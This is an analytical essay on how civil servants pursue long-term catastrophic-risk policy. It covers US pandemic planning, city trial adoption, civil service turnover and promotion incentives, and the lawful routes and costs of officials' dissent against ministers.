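In the pandemic case, President George W. Bush was interested before the officials had a plan. He read John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza in the summer of 2005, while a deadly strain of bird flu was spreading from Asia. In August, Hurricane Katrina embarrassed his government and made it anxious about the next disaster. On November 1 he published a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked for $7.1 billion from Congress, which approved $3.8 billion in December.

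Rajeev Venkayya, a doctor on the White House staff, led the planning. He brought in two other doctors, Richard Hatchett from the health department and Carter Mecher from the Department of Veterans Affairs. They had to work out what the country could do in the months before a vaccine was ready. Many experts thought it could do very little, and British planners assumed much the same in their 2011 influenza strategy.

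Hatchett and Mecher came to think that several partly effective measures might work if communities started them early and all at once. People who fell ill would stay home with their households, schools would close, and adults would cancel gatherings and work from home where they could. Computer models supported the idea, but many public health officials did not trust them, so the two men also looked at what American cities had done in 1918.

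With the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, they compared 17 cities. Those that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about half as high as those that did not. The difference in total deaths was smaller, around 20 percent, and statistically weaker. Cities that acted early may also have differed in other ways, and some had a second wave after they lifted their restrictions. The comparison was useful evidence that early measures lower the peak, but much less secure evidence that they prevent deaths overall.

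Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and three colleagues argued in 2006 that there was little evidence for several such measures and that long closures could do considerable damage. Even so, in February 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidance that recommended closing schools for up to 12 weeks in the most severe pandemics.

The three doctors would not have had this job without the money and attention that Bush and the bird flu brought, but the doctors did more to shape what the guidance said. A different team could easily have written a plan about vaccines and antiviral drugs, which received most of the money. But other researchers were studying the same measures at the time, and a separate 2007 study of 43 cities in the 1918 pandemic reached similar conclusions. The idea might therefore have entered the guidance later without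 Hatchett and Mecher.

Officials then had to keep the plan from being dropped. When swine flu appeared in 2009, the CDC advised schools with cases to close, then withdrew the advice within days because the virus seemed mild. When it revised the guidance in 2017, it kept school closures.

By January 2020 Mecher was back at the Department of Veterans Affairs. On January 28 he warned a group of officials and doctors by email that the new coronavirus would be bad, and he spent the following weeks pressing for early closures. The White House did not recommend broad social distancing until March 16, when the virus was already spreading widely in several cities. Governors and school districts ordered most of the closures.

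The country therefore used the plan's measures without its timing. Many districts also kept schools closed for much longer than the plan's 12 weeks. The plan was meant for influenza, which children spread very efficiently, but children turned out to be less important in spreading Covid-19. It is hard to tell how far the old guidance influenced the governors. They had also watched hospitals in northern Italy fill up, and might have closed schools even without the 2007 plan.

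Thirteen years of preparation gave officials a set of measures they could name and defend, but Mecher still did not get the decision he wanted in February because the people who could make it were not ready.

### Which tested ideas did US cities keep?

Individual cases like these cannot show how often a good proposal survives. A study of American cities comes closer, though it concerns only letters and emails. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that uses psychology to improve public services. Each trial tested a small change, such as simpler wording in a demand for an unpaid traffic fine. From March 2021, the researchers contacted every department and asked whether it still used the new version.

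The cities had adopted 27 percent of the changes. Good results made little difference. Cities adopted 30 percent of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25 percent of those that had appeared to make things worse. They adopted 38 percent of the changes with the largest effects and 17 percent of those with the smallest, but this gap could be due to chance. Persistence was modestly associated with adoption. The rate was 33 percent where the city employee who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19 percent where that person had left.

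By far the best predictor was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial.

| Type of message | Trials | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city already sent it | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| The city created it for the trial | 52 | 6 | 12% |

Researchers and staff of similar organisations had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues found that printing costs did not explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run did not explain it either, because it also appeared between trials within the same city.

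The researchers think the main reason is inertia. A city has to decide whether to send a message at all, and then what it should say. If it already sends a letter every month, somebody has the job of sending it, and changing the text is easy. With a new letter, nobody has that job once the trial ends. In nearly every case where a city dropped a new message, it sent nothing instead. When the researchers asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful changes, they chose having decision-makers treat the changes as a priority over money, training or staff, and ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last.

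Nobody assigned old and new messages at random, so some hidden difference between them may explain part of the gap. A duty on biotechnology companies also attracts opposition that a letter about parking fines does not. Still, the result suggests that an official should look for an existing form, grant or inspection to adapt before she proposes a new scheme. If laboratories already send the government an annual return, she could add a question about where they buy their DNA, and someone would read the answers next year even if she had left.

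In the 1990s, Space Command staff tried many times to get asteroid observation funded as a separate item in the Air Force budget, but the leadership repeatedly refused. Kiziah, in *Air Force and NASA Activities To Address The Threat of Asteroid/Comet-Earth Impacts*, describes a telescope project called LINEAR, which staff justified as a way to spot possibly hostile spacecraft. It used a sensitive detector that the Air Force had developed to improve its tracking of objects in deep space. From March 1998, LINEAR made more than 70 percent of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects.

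### The campaigns that nobody writes up

Those refusals are on record because Lieutenant Colonel Rex Kiziah wrote a student paper on the subject at the Air War College in 1999. Most failed campaigns leave only old drafts. Researchers call the resulting distortion survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions about all cases from only those that lasted.

Published cases can greatly overstate how often officials succeed. Of the 98 published cases of local policy change, 78 percent succeeded, but that rate could arise even if most attempts failed. Suppose that 1,000 officials campaign for a policy change and 100 succeed. If researchers write up 50 of the successes and only 14 of the 900 failures, 78 percent of the published cases will be successes, although 90 percent of the officials failed. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

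The same problem affects advice about character. Mintrom warns that people who give up achieve nothing, which is nearly true by definition. To find out whether persistence helps, one would need to know how many persistent people also achieved nothing. Success may also cause persistence, since an official whose superiors encourage her has a good reason to continue.

The Space Command staff were persistent and asked for little. The Air Force was spending about $250,000 a year on asteroid observation and planned to stop in 2000. The funding continued, and was due to grow, after a senior Pentagon official raised it directly with the commander of the Air Force's research laboratory. Kiziah estimated that another $3 million to $5 million a year would be enough to identify the dangerous objects within a decade. The Air Force had $1.2 billion for science and technology at the time. But planetary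 defence was not one of Space Command's missions, and senior managers disliked even the phrase "NEO threat" (NEO stands for near-Earth object).

Johnson worked at Space Command during part of this period, and Kiziah heard about the failed budget requests from an unnamed officer who had helped write the 1994 paper. The same cause, with some of the same people behind it, therefore made no progress at Space Command but did well at NASA. Johnson's personality presumably did not change when he moved, but NASA had an order from Congress, and later a budget that he could try to increase. Time may also explain some of the difference, because the Chelyabinsk meteor came ten years after his move.

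Richard Clarke, a career official who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, had warned about al-Qaeda for years under President Clinton. On January 25, 2001, five days after George W. Bush took office, Clarke urgently requested a cabinet-level meeting on the group. The meeting took place on September 4, a week before the September 11 attacks. Despite his expertise, years of experience and an office close to the president's, Clarke could not get the subject onto the agenda in time.

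At a public hearing in 2004, a member of the commission investigating the September 11 attacks asked Richard Clarke whether they could have been prevented if the government had adopted everything he recommended in January 2001. Clarke said no, so by his own account even a successful campaign would have come too late to prevent them.

The public knows about Clarke's memos because a commission published them after al-Qaeda had killed thousands of people. Without the attack, few people would have read them, and his colleagues might remember him as someone who exaggerated the threat. The failures on record are therefore also a biased sample, since they include many officials whose warnings came true and few who spent a decade on a danger that never materialized.

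This makes it hard to advise someone whose proposal has already failed several times. Mintrom concedes that quitting can be sensible but gives no rule for when. An official could at least ask what would have to change for her proposal to be accepted. If it requires a new budget line that three ministers have refused, she might do better to put the same requirement into an existing programme, or to move to an agency that already has the duty, as Johnson did. If only a catastrophe would get it accepted, she can update the draft in an afternoon each year and spend the rest of her time on something else.

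## What do career incentives do to long-term work?

Civil servants in Whitehall usually earn more by changing jobs. Lindley Johnson worked on asteroids at NASA for two decades, but a British policy official who stayed with one danger for that long would probably have given up several pay rises. Officials also win promotion by showing interview panels visible results, which they cannot do for a disaster that did not happen. Many therefore leave a subject soon after they have begun to understand it. Yet studies of American and Indian officials suggest that ambition and movement can also make people work harder and try new things, so it is not obvious that officials should stay where they are.

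### Why officials move on

Until the 2010s, many British civil servants moved up a pay scale with each year they served. The government has since stopped this, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026*. An official now normally starts at the bottom of the pay band for her grade and stays there, however good she becomes at the job (Gandon, *Civil Unrest*, 2023). Beyond the general annual pay rise, she can earn more only by winning a promotion or moving to a department that pays more for the same grade. Departments set their own pay for grades below the senior civil service. In the most junior grades, median pay is £38,460 at the Department for Transport and £24,200 at the Ministry of Justice, though the two departments also employ different mixes of staff.

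Managers who cannot raise someone's pay sometimes promote her early instead, or advertise her job at a higher grade. The Institute for Government counts 132 percent more officials in the two grades just below the senior civil service than in 2010, and thinks these practices are part of the reason. Colleagues who seek promotion sooner may overtake an official who waits until she has mastered her subject.

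Amy Gandon resigned from the civil service in 2022 after working in five departments in five years, then interviewed 50 current and recent officials for the think tank Reform. Most worked in policy and were under 35, and many came from her own network, so the interviews cannot show how common their experiences were. One described a team where nobody had stayed more than a year and colleagues saw staying longer as a sign of low ambition. Another said junior policy staff lasted 18 months at most, and a team losing half its people that often could not do anything long-term.

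Promotion also depends on what an applicant can show. She has to compete for the new post, often in front of people who have never worked with her. She can cite a bill she took through Parliament or a summit she organised, but a risk she kept small makes a poor example. When superiors can measure only part of a job, staff put their effort into that part, which economists call a multitasking problem.

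Preventing rare disasters is an extreme case. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone uses mail-order DNA to start an epidemic, and an official's screening rule halves it. Over her three-year posting, the chance of seeing no such epidemic is 97 percent without the rule and 98.5 percent with it. Her managers will almost certainly see no epidemic either way, so they could not tell whether she had achieved anything and could not reward her for it.

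Career incentives can reward a civil servant for publishing a rule or running an emergency exercise, which has a date, a list of participants and a report at the end. Carrying out the exercise's recommendations may take five years and produce nothing she can cite in a job application. This may help explain why British governments failed to act on lessons from their pandemic exercises.

Some people will stay despite the career incentives to leave. Someone who joined the government because she feared an engineered pandemic may accept lower pay to keep working on preventing one. But she also depends on lawyers, finance staff and managers who remember what they agreed last year, and most of them have ordinary career motives.

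### How many stay?

The Institute for Government estimates that turnover in the British civil service, the share of staff who leave or move to another department in a year, fell from 12.7 percent in 2023/24 to 8.9 percent in 2024/25. Most of the fall came from fewer moves between departments, while the number of people leaving the service fell only slightly.

A record 5.2 percent of officials changed department in 2023/24, Civil Service World reported, after Rishi Sunak's government created three new departments in 2023. The share fell in 2024/25, when several departments had reportedly frozen recruitment, which may have left officials with fewer jobs to move to. The Institute for Government warns ministers not to mistake this fall for a lasting improvement, because the reasons for moving have not changed.

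Official statisticians use a narrower measure, counting only people who leave the civil service altogether. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics* (2025) puts this rate at 7.1 percent for 2024/25. It fell to 6.9 percent in 2025/26, the lowest in five years, according to Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*. But another 11,855 officials moved between departments that year, up from 10,200 the year before. Including them brings the total to about 9 percent, so turnover on the broader measure seems to have stopped falling.

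A short calculation shows what such rates mean for a unit's memory. If a share *q* of the staff leaves each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, the chance that a particular official is still there after *n* years is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the unit leaves each year, a civil servant's chance of still being there after five years is 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24 percent. If 8.9 percent leave each year, the chance is 63 percent.

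One can also ask whether she will be there when a policy window opens. Take the imaginary window that has a 5 percent chance of opening in any year, and write *p* for that chance. The probability that it opens before she leaves is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

| Share of staff leaving each year | Still there after 5 years | Still there after 10 years | In post when the window opens |
|---|---|---|---|
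| 25% | 24% | 6% | 17% |
| 12.7% | 51% | 26% | 29% |
| 8.9% | 63% | 39% | 37% |

Even at the lowest rate, she will probably have left before her chance comes. Lengths of stay vary more in real units, where some people leave within months and a few stay for decades.

The 8.9 percent figure also understates how much expertise departments lose. An official who moves from DNA screening to rural broadband may stay in the science department, but the screening team still loses her. The government publishes no data on such moves. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* says that far more people move within departments than between them, and calls the published figures a "major under-estimate" of internal movement. The error may grow during a recruitment freeze, because managers may offer vacancies to their own department's staff first.

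The national average is also a poor guide to policy teams, because more than half of all civil servants run services such as prisons and benefit offices, and only about 7 percent work in policy. Staff in large operational departments tend to move less than staff in small policy departments, most of which are in London, where an official can change departments without moving house. The Cabinet Office lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2021/22, and almost three-quarters of them went elsewhere in the civil service.

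Turnover at the health department reached 51 percent in the same year, up from 14 percent. About 1,300 of its staff moved to other parts of the civil service. The Institute for Government suggests this was probably because the department was winding down work it had taken on during the pandemic. Releasing people who had come for an emergency made sense, but some of them must have learned a great deal about running a pandemic response, and the department would have to find them again for the next one.

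### The 2019 report and its corrections

Much of the British debate goes back to the Institute for Government's 2019 report *Moving on*. It found that several departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, were losing a quarter of their staff each year. The Treasury's welfare policy team and the housing ministry's homelessness team had changed almost completely in three years. If a quarter of a team leaves each year, 42 percent should remain after three, so these teams were losing people much faster than their departments.

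The Institute for Government later published two corrections. The report had said that senior civil servants stay in a post for less than two years on average, but the data showed that those in post on a given day had been there for less than two years on average so far. If every official stayed exactly four years and their starting dates were evenly spread, the average time served on any given day would be two years. The original claim still circulates, for instance in *First degree churn* (Sasse, 2019), an article by one of the people behind the report.

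The other correction was to the claim that seven departments lost at least 30 percent of their senior officials to other departments each year. That figure also included people who had left the civil service.

The report estimated that excessive turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That is less than £200 per civil servant, too little to worry a finance ministry. The Institute for Government argues that the indirect costs are higher, and points to changes of leadership on Universal Credit, a troubled reform of welfare payments. An Irish summary of the report, IPA (2019), mentions a farm payments scheme that had four senior officials in charge in three years, each with different priorities. David Freud, welfare minister for more than six years, complained that he had seen the "third, fourth, fifth generation" of officials in the same job, according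 to the Institute for Government's *The government is right to want to reduce civil service turnover*.

Freud's complaint reverses the usual picture, in which politicians come and go while permanent officials remember past decisions. If an official working on a danger that develops slowly and her minister are both replaced every two years, neither may know why their predecessors rejected an idea.

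Other evidence suggests that the loss is moderate. The American cities that tested changes to their letters and emails were only modestly more likely to keep a change if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there.

### Do other countries keep people longer?

Career rules are easier to compare across countries than turnover rates, which depend heavily on which moves statisticians count. *Politicization, Bureaucratic Legalism, and Innovative Attitudes in the Public Sector* (Lapuente and Suzuki, 2020) ranked 19 European countries by how closed their civil services were, using national experts' judgements. In a closed service, officials enter by examination, stay for life and work under special employment laws. France, Belgium, Italy, Croatia, Austria and Germany were among the most closed, while Britain, Sweden, Finland and Denmark were among the most open.

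Officials who spend their whole careers in government can still change jobs often. Members of the Indian Administrative Service, an elite corps of about 3,600 officers who run government departments, normally serve until they retire. Their average posting lasts 16 months, according to *The Glittering Prizes* (Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues, 2020). A country could therefore report very low civil service turnover even if its officials often changed subjects.

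### The case for moving around

Manuel Teodoro, an American political scientist, found evidence that officials who move between organisations can be better at starting new policies. He surveyed municipal police chiefs and water utility managers, and compared their careers with the new policies their agencies had adopted (Teodoro 2009). Agency heads who came from another organisation were more likely than those who had risen from within to start innovations that were fashionable in their profession.

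*Bureaucratic Ambition* (Teodoro, 2011) argues that newcomers bring their profession's priorities with them, and that career ambition can also give officials a reason to innovate. A police chief who hopes to run a bigger force needs to be known outside her own city, and a successful new programme may help. If she can rise only within her own department, she has more reason to please her current superiors. Teodoro accepts that this may make her more accountable, which matters to anyone who worries about officials pursuing their own projects.

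The finding may give outsiders too much credit, because a city council that wants change may hire an outsider to bring it about. Teodoro argues that innovation happens where a government wants it and a mobile administrator is available to supply it. His article also measures who started innovations, not who kept them going for ten years. And the innovations were ones that other police chiefs or water managers already admired. An official would gain much less of a reputation from preparing for a catastrophe that her profession rarely discusses.

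Most importantly, a police chief who moves to another city takes 20 years of knowledge about policing with her, while a British official who moves from biosecurity to housing can no longer use most of what she knows. Johnson's career looks more like the police chief's, since he kept working on the same subject when he moved from the Air Force to NASA. Teodoro's results are therefore a reason to let people change employers, but they give little support to the habit of changing subjects.

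Lapuente and Suzuki tested part of Teodoro's idea on more than 5,000 senior managers in Europe. Managers in closed services were more likely to say that they avoided upsetting the status quo, but they were no less interested in new ideas and no less willing to take risks. When the researchers combined these three attitudes into one index, the link with closed careers was not statistically significant. There was a clearer link with political interference in appointments, as managers were less receptive to new ideas in countries where political connections did more to decide who got jobs. The study measured managers' self-reported attitudes, not their behavior, and did not cover the United States, where some policy staff have recently lost job protection.

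### What a distant promotion does

Evidence from India suggests that it would be a mistake for a government to make promotion matter less, even if moving for promotion damages long-term work. An officer in the Indian Administrative Service becomes eligible for the top pay scale after 30 years. Before 1998 officers had to retire at 58, so someone who joined at 24 could qualify, but someone who joined at 29 would retire a year too early. When the government raised the retirement age to 60, the officer who joined at 29 could qualify too.

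Bertrand and colleagues used this to study how the hope of promotion affects officers. They asked other officials, politicians, business people, journalists and civil society groups to rate named officers from 1 to 5. Officers who had joined too old to reach the top were rated lower for effectiveness and for resisting improper political pressure, and were more likely to be suspended. Older entrants may differ from younger ones in other ways, but lost prospects are the more likely explanation, because the gap in ratings disappeared among officers who joined after the reform and the gap in suspensions disappeared even among those who had joined before it.

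The top job brought more pay (25 percent more than the one below, on average), a larger pension and a good deal of prestige. The prospect of getting it could affect how people worked decades earlier. A specialist post with no prospect of promotion might therefore discourage the person in it, much as the old retirement age discouraged late entrants. If the government wants a biosecurity expert to stay for 15 years, it probably has to offer her a reward at the end.

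The study is less informative about quiet preventive work, because people rate an official on what they have seen or heard of her and may miss her contribution to avoiding a disaster. The officers also changed posts so often that the results cannot show whether longer postings would have been better.

Promotion criteria matter too. *Traveling Agents*, which uses the career histories of 2,800 Indian officers, argues that junior officials invest too little in skill when politicians control postings, because loyalty to a particular politician offers another way to succeed. British promotion works differently, but officials there also respond to its rules. If panels prefer candidates who have worked on five subjects, ambitious officials will move from subject to subject.

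### Paying people to stay

The simplest remedy is to let officials earn more without changing jobs. British digital and data specialists can already do this if they perform well, and the Cabinet Office is considering something similar for senior civil servants. Such schemes are common elsewhere. Most American federal employees have ten pay steps within their grade and move up one every one to three years if their work is acceptable. European Union officials normally move up a step every two years. These rules remove one reason to leave a subject, though their existence doesn't show that people stay in it longer.

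The Institute for Government wants to extend pay progression across the civil service, and says the government should at least evaluate the schemes it has. The case for this is good in London policy teams but weaker elsewhere. The Institute says the civil service has the opposite problem outside the capital, where staff stay too long and become unproductive. A rise for every year served would also reward those staff.

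Managers would therefore have to decide who deserves the money. If they give it to whoever launched the most initiatives, an official who spent the year fixing an old plan will be no better off. Paying officials for knowledge they have demonstrated would be safer, and the government has said it plans to link pay to capability, starting with senior staff. Pay is only part of the problem, though, because officials who want more responsibility will still look for it elsewhere.

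The FDA, a union for senior officials, had a different objection to the 2019 report's proposals. Its general secretary, Dave Penman, called them "sticking plasters" that concentrated on a small group while leaving a weak pay system in place. Penman had an interest in higher pay for all his members, but he had a point about small groups, because a few well-paid specialists in engineered viruses will get less done if the lawyers and budget staff around them keep leaving.

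Minimum terms in a post cost less. The Foreign Office sets them for some roles and has some of the lowest turnover of any department. The Institute for Government thinks the terms may be helping, but the Foreign Office has had low turnover for a long time, so it is hard to tell how much they contribute. Other departments have introduced an expected length of stay for senior posts, but it is not part of the contract.

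Minimum terms could have a considerable effect if people obeyed them. Suppose everyone in a unit stayed for three years, after which a quarter left each year as before. The chance that an official would still be there after five years would rise from 24 to 56 percent. But people may treat the minimum as a target and leave as soon as it ends. Some would stop trying before then, and good candidates might avoid posts that tied them down. A minimum term also cannot stop anyone from resigning from the civil service.

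A specialist career track would let an official earn promotions by moving between jobs in the same field. She might work on DNA screening in the science department, then on outbreaks at the UK Health Security Agency, and later run a biosecurity team at the Home Office. In each job she would bring an outsider's view without having to learn a new subject. This fits Teodoro's findings about police chiefs, and it preserves the prospect of promotion that mattered so much in India.

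Some evidence suggests that managing careers this way can work. The Institute for Government reports that the project delivery function, which sets standards for people who run government projects, helped to reduce turnover among the senior officials responsible for them. Most other functions have published career pathways too. But the result may not carry over to ongoing work such as preventing pandemics, because project leaders have a defined end point to stay for.

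Biosecurity and AI safety are also small fields. They may have only a handful of senior posts, and a capable official could wait years for one to open. People who have worked together for a long time may come to share blind spots, as Britain's influenza planners did. A career track would need to admit people from universities, companies and other departments at every level, even though this makes promotion less certain for those already on it.

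For work on catastrophic risk, specialist tracks still look like the best of these remedies, preferably with some pay progression for people waiting for the next post. Minimum terms seem more useful for stopping people from leaving mid-project. None of the three has been carefully tested in a policy team of this kind.

They would also do little to help officials get credit for prevention. Managers could judge officials partly on things an inquiry would ask about after a disaster, such as whether the stockpile exists and whether anyone carried out the recommendations from the last exercise. That would give officials something to show for years without a disaster. But Bertrand and colleagues cite research by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger in which monitoring led to box-ticking and fewer completed projects. An official with 40 recommendations could complete the 30 easiest and report good progress.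 Her manager would need to know the subject well to notice which ten were missing, and may be too new to the job to know it.

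## How far may an official push against superiors, and at what cost?

Suppose the official who works on DNA screening proposes a legal duty to check orders, and her minister decides to keep the voluntary guidance. She thinks this is a dangerous mistake. She must carry out the decision if it is lawful, but she has several lawful ways to contest it. The mildest carry little risk for her and can give the minister new information. Others bring in auditors, legislators or the public, and officials who use them often lose their jobs or their influence.

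### Putting an objection on paper

She can start by writing to the minister again. This works best if she has something new to report, such as a company's recent sale of a dangerous sequence to a stranger. If she only repeats an argument the minister has already rejected, she will use up some of the minister's patience, which she may need later.

An official can also ask her superiors to record her objection in the file. The record cannot stop the policy by itself, but it prevents anyone from later claiming that nobody foresaw the danger. Superiors who know that an inquiry may later examine the file might reconsider. She risks a reputation for being difficult, which would hurt her chances of promotion.

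After that, most British officials have few options inside their department. They can refuse to do illegal work, but someone who cannot bring herself to work on a lawful policy has to find another role or leave, according to the Institute for Government.

Permanent secretaries can go further, because they head departments and Parliament holds them personally responsible for spending. If a proposal is irregular, improper, unfeasible or poor value for money, they can ask for a ministerial direction, a written order to go ahead. A minister who gives the direction takes responsibility, and the government normally publishes the exchange. In June 2020 Sam Beckett, the acting head of the business department, asked for a direction before the government put about £400 million into OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company. She warned that taxpayers could lose all of it. The minister, Alok Sharma, gave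 the direction and the purchase went ahead.

The prospect of such a letter probably stops some bad ideas before anyone has to write one. But it doesn't much help an official whose minister is doing too little. A decision not to regulate DNA orders, for example, costs the department almost nothing this year, so the permanent secretary has no spending to object to.

### Going around the chain of command

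American diplomats can formally disagree with policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War. Messages go to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who must reply to the writers, and department rules forbid reprisals. These rules have not always protected dissenters. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, forwarded one of the first dissents in 1971, about killings by Pakistan's army, and the Nixon administration recalled him within months.

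In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, about two dozen staff at the embassy there used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to urge a faster evacuation. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, read the message. The government announced evacuation flights for Afghan interpreters at about the same time, but it had already been planning them, so it is unclear what the message changed.

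An American official who finds wrongdoing, not just a bad policy, can report it to her agency's inspector general. Inspectors general can demand documents, interview staff and report to Congress, but they cannot order an agency to change. Presidents can also remove them, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

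Federal law also protects whistleblowers who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It generally does not protect someone who disagrees with a lawful policy. It would probably cover an official who reported that a government laboratory was mishandling a virus, but probably not one who thought the president should regulate AI models more strictly.

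British law protects some disclosures too, occasionally even to the press. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, spoke anonymously to the BBC about Britain's chaotic evacuation from Kabul. She lost her security clearance and her job when her name came out. In February 2025, about three years after the disclosure, an employment tribunal ruled that the Foreign Office had dismissed her unfairly.

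An official's last lawful step is to resign. Jonathan Jones, the head of the Government Legal Department, did so in September 2020 over the legality of the UK Internal Market Bill. His resignation made the dispute front-page news, and the House of Lords later voted to remove the disputed clauses. Ministers dropped them in December, but only after reaching an agreement with the EU that made them unnecessary. Few officials are senior enough for their resignation to attract that much attention, and if the only one who understands DNA screening resigns, the minister may simply get less advice about it.

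### A legal duty to look ahead

These steps mostly help an official contest a particular decision or report wrongdoing. New Zealand created a channel that seems better suited to distant dangers. Its Public Service Act 2020 required the head of each government department to publish, at least every three years, a long-term insights briefing on trends, risks and opportunities the country may face. Department heads had to consult the public on both the subject and a draft.

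Officials were to prepare these briefings independently of ministers. A minister presented each briefing to Parliament but could not approve or rewrite it. On paper, this gave officials much more freedom than a British official has when drafting a submission. However, they could describe the strengths and weaknesses of policy options but not say which they preferred, and ministers did not have to act on the briefings. Department heads also had to keep working with the ministers whose policies a frank briefing might embarrass.

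In August 2025 New Zealand's prime minister's department and environment ministry published a draft briefing on resilience to hazards. In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) praised it for recognising that disasters can be catastrophic and for putting prevention ahead of response. But they found it dealt mainly with familiar natural hazards and left out many of the worst possibilities, including nuclear war. A nuclear war abroad could reduce New Zealand's harvests and cut off the imported fuel its farm machinery needs.

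Officials were legally free to write about nuclear war in the draft but did not. Boyd and Wilson blame methods built around local hazards and what they call an "institutional aversion to 'scaring the public'". They are campaigners as well as researchers (Boyd runs a charity concerned with such catastrophes), so they would probably have wanted more in almost any draft. But the gap they identify is real, and ministers' power to censor doesn't seem to explain it. The department may just have kept to the hazards it was used to planning for, such as earthquakes.

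Boyd and Wilson would prefer a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks or a chief risk officer, who would raise the subjects that departments leave out. In a survey they helped run, 56 to 63 percent of New Zealanders supported such reforms.

### Rick Bright and the malaria drugs

Rick Bright, a career official, ran BARDA, the American agency that funds vaccines and treatments for pandemics and biological attacks. In April 2020, the health department moved him to a narrower job on Covid-19 testing at the National Institutes of Health. Bright said his superiors were punishing him for resisting pressure to make two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, widely available to Covid-19 patients without good evidence. He had also given a journalist emails about the drugs.

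In May Bright complained to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers. He alleged that superiors had also ignored his warnings about a shortage of masks and had steered contracts to favoured companies. The department denied retaliating and pointed out that Bright himself had signed the request to authorise the drugs for emergency use. He replied that the request was a compromise, because it limited the drugs to hospital patients.

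The Office of Special Counsel found reasonable grounds to believe that the transfer was retaliation and asked the department to reinstate Bright while the office investigated, but the department did not. He testified to Congress, and in October he resigned, saying his managers had given him no meaningful work. In August 2021, under a new president, the department settled his complaint with back pay and compensation. No board or court ever ruled on his account of the transfer.

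He was probably right about the drugs. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew their emergency authorisation in June 2020 because they were unlikely to work. By his own account, he had also kept them from wider use that spring. But he lost control of BARDA just as it was beginning to spend billions of dollars on vaccines. Legal protection won him compensation, but the settlement came 16 months later, too late to give him any say in that spending.

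### Should officials resist at all?

Political scientists have argued about this since at least 1940, when Carl Friedrich of Harvard claimed that modern government had become too technical for legislators to supervise closely. He thought officials therefore also had to answer to their fellow experts' standards and to public feeling. Herman Finer replied the next year that officials who decide for themselves what the public needs will end up ruling it.

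Finer's side makes the strong argument that voters can remove a minister but not an official who quietly undermines her. An official's certainty is also poor evidence that she is right, since someone delaying a vaccine programme out of conviction feels as certain as someone delaying a dangerous experiment. The case for obedience is weaker when a mistake cannot be undone, because it relies on voters finding out what went wrong and choosing better next time. A better choice at the next election cannot help people already killed by an engineered virus, and voters may never find out about the mistake if officials keep quiet.

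People who defend acting on conscience and expertise can point to these cases. A handful of officials may be the only people who know about a danger, and they have duties to the law and the public as well as to their superiors. But an expert on viruses has no special authority to decide how much money or freedom a country should give up to avoid a virus. Experts can also share the same mistake, as Britain's influenza planners did.

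Acting alone brings a further danger, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 30 officials know how to make a virus more infectious, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each has a small chance, *p*, of wrongly concluding that the public ought to know. If *n* officials judge independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

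1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 30 officials each have an independent 3 percent chance of wrongly deciding to act, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one of them will. An official who finds that nobody else wants to act should therefore take this as evidence against acting, though it is weaker evidence if her colleagues are silent because they are afraid.

In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), Rosemary O'Leary, an American scholar of public administration, describes how career officials work against their superiors' wishes, usually in secret, which she calls "guerrilla government". They may leak documents, write letters for campaign groups to send, suggest questions to legislators or carry out orders slowly. In one of her main cases, four federal employees in Nevada quietly worked with environmental groups to get water for wetlands that were drying out. In 1990 Congress passed a law that allowed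 the government to buy water for the wetlands.

The best argument for these guerrillas is that open objection sometimes fails for bad reasons, and the wetlands might have dried out while officials waited for a more sympathetic superior. The strongest objection is that nobody can check a decision they do not know about. The Nevada case is easier to defend than most because Congress voted on the result in public, whereas an official who slows down an order she dislikes does not submit her judgement to anyone.

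O'Leary thinks managers will never get rid of guerrillas, and that they should hear dissent early so that fewer people resort to secrecy. She does not claim that guerrillas are usually right. Her case studies cannot show how often covert resistance does good, because books like hers rarely include officials who were never caught.

For someone working on catastrophic risk, secrecy seems unwise in most circumstances. She needs ministers to trust an unfamiliar warning, and if they discover that she has been working against them, they may stop trusting her colleagues too. The discovery would also give critics who suspect donor-funded fellows of serving an outside cause a much stronger case.

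### Schedule Policy/Career in late 2026

The Trump administration believes that many American officials already behave like O'Leary's guerrillas. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), which proposed Schedule Policy/Career, called it "well documented" that many career staff pursue their own policy preferences instead of the president's agenda. The agency's director, Scott Kupor, later wrote that there were many clear examples of staff resisting or slowing the president's initiatives, though FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* noted that he gave no evidence for this.

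Trump's June order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, instead cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove a serious underperformer. If these figures are accurate, they are a good reason to make dismissal easier, but they are not evidence that officials sabotage policy.

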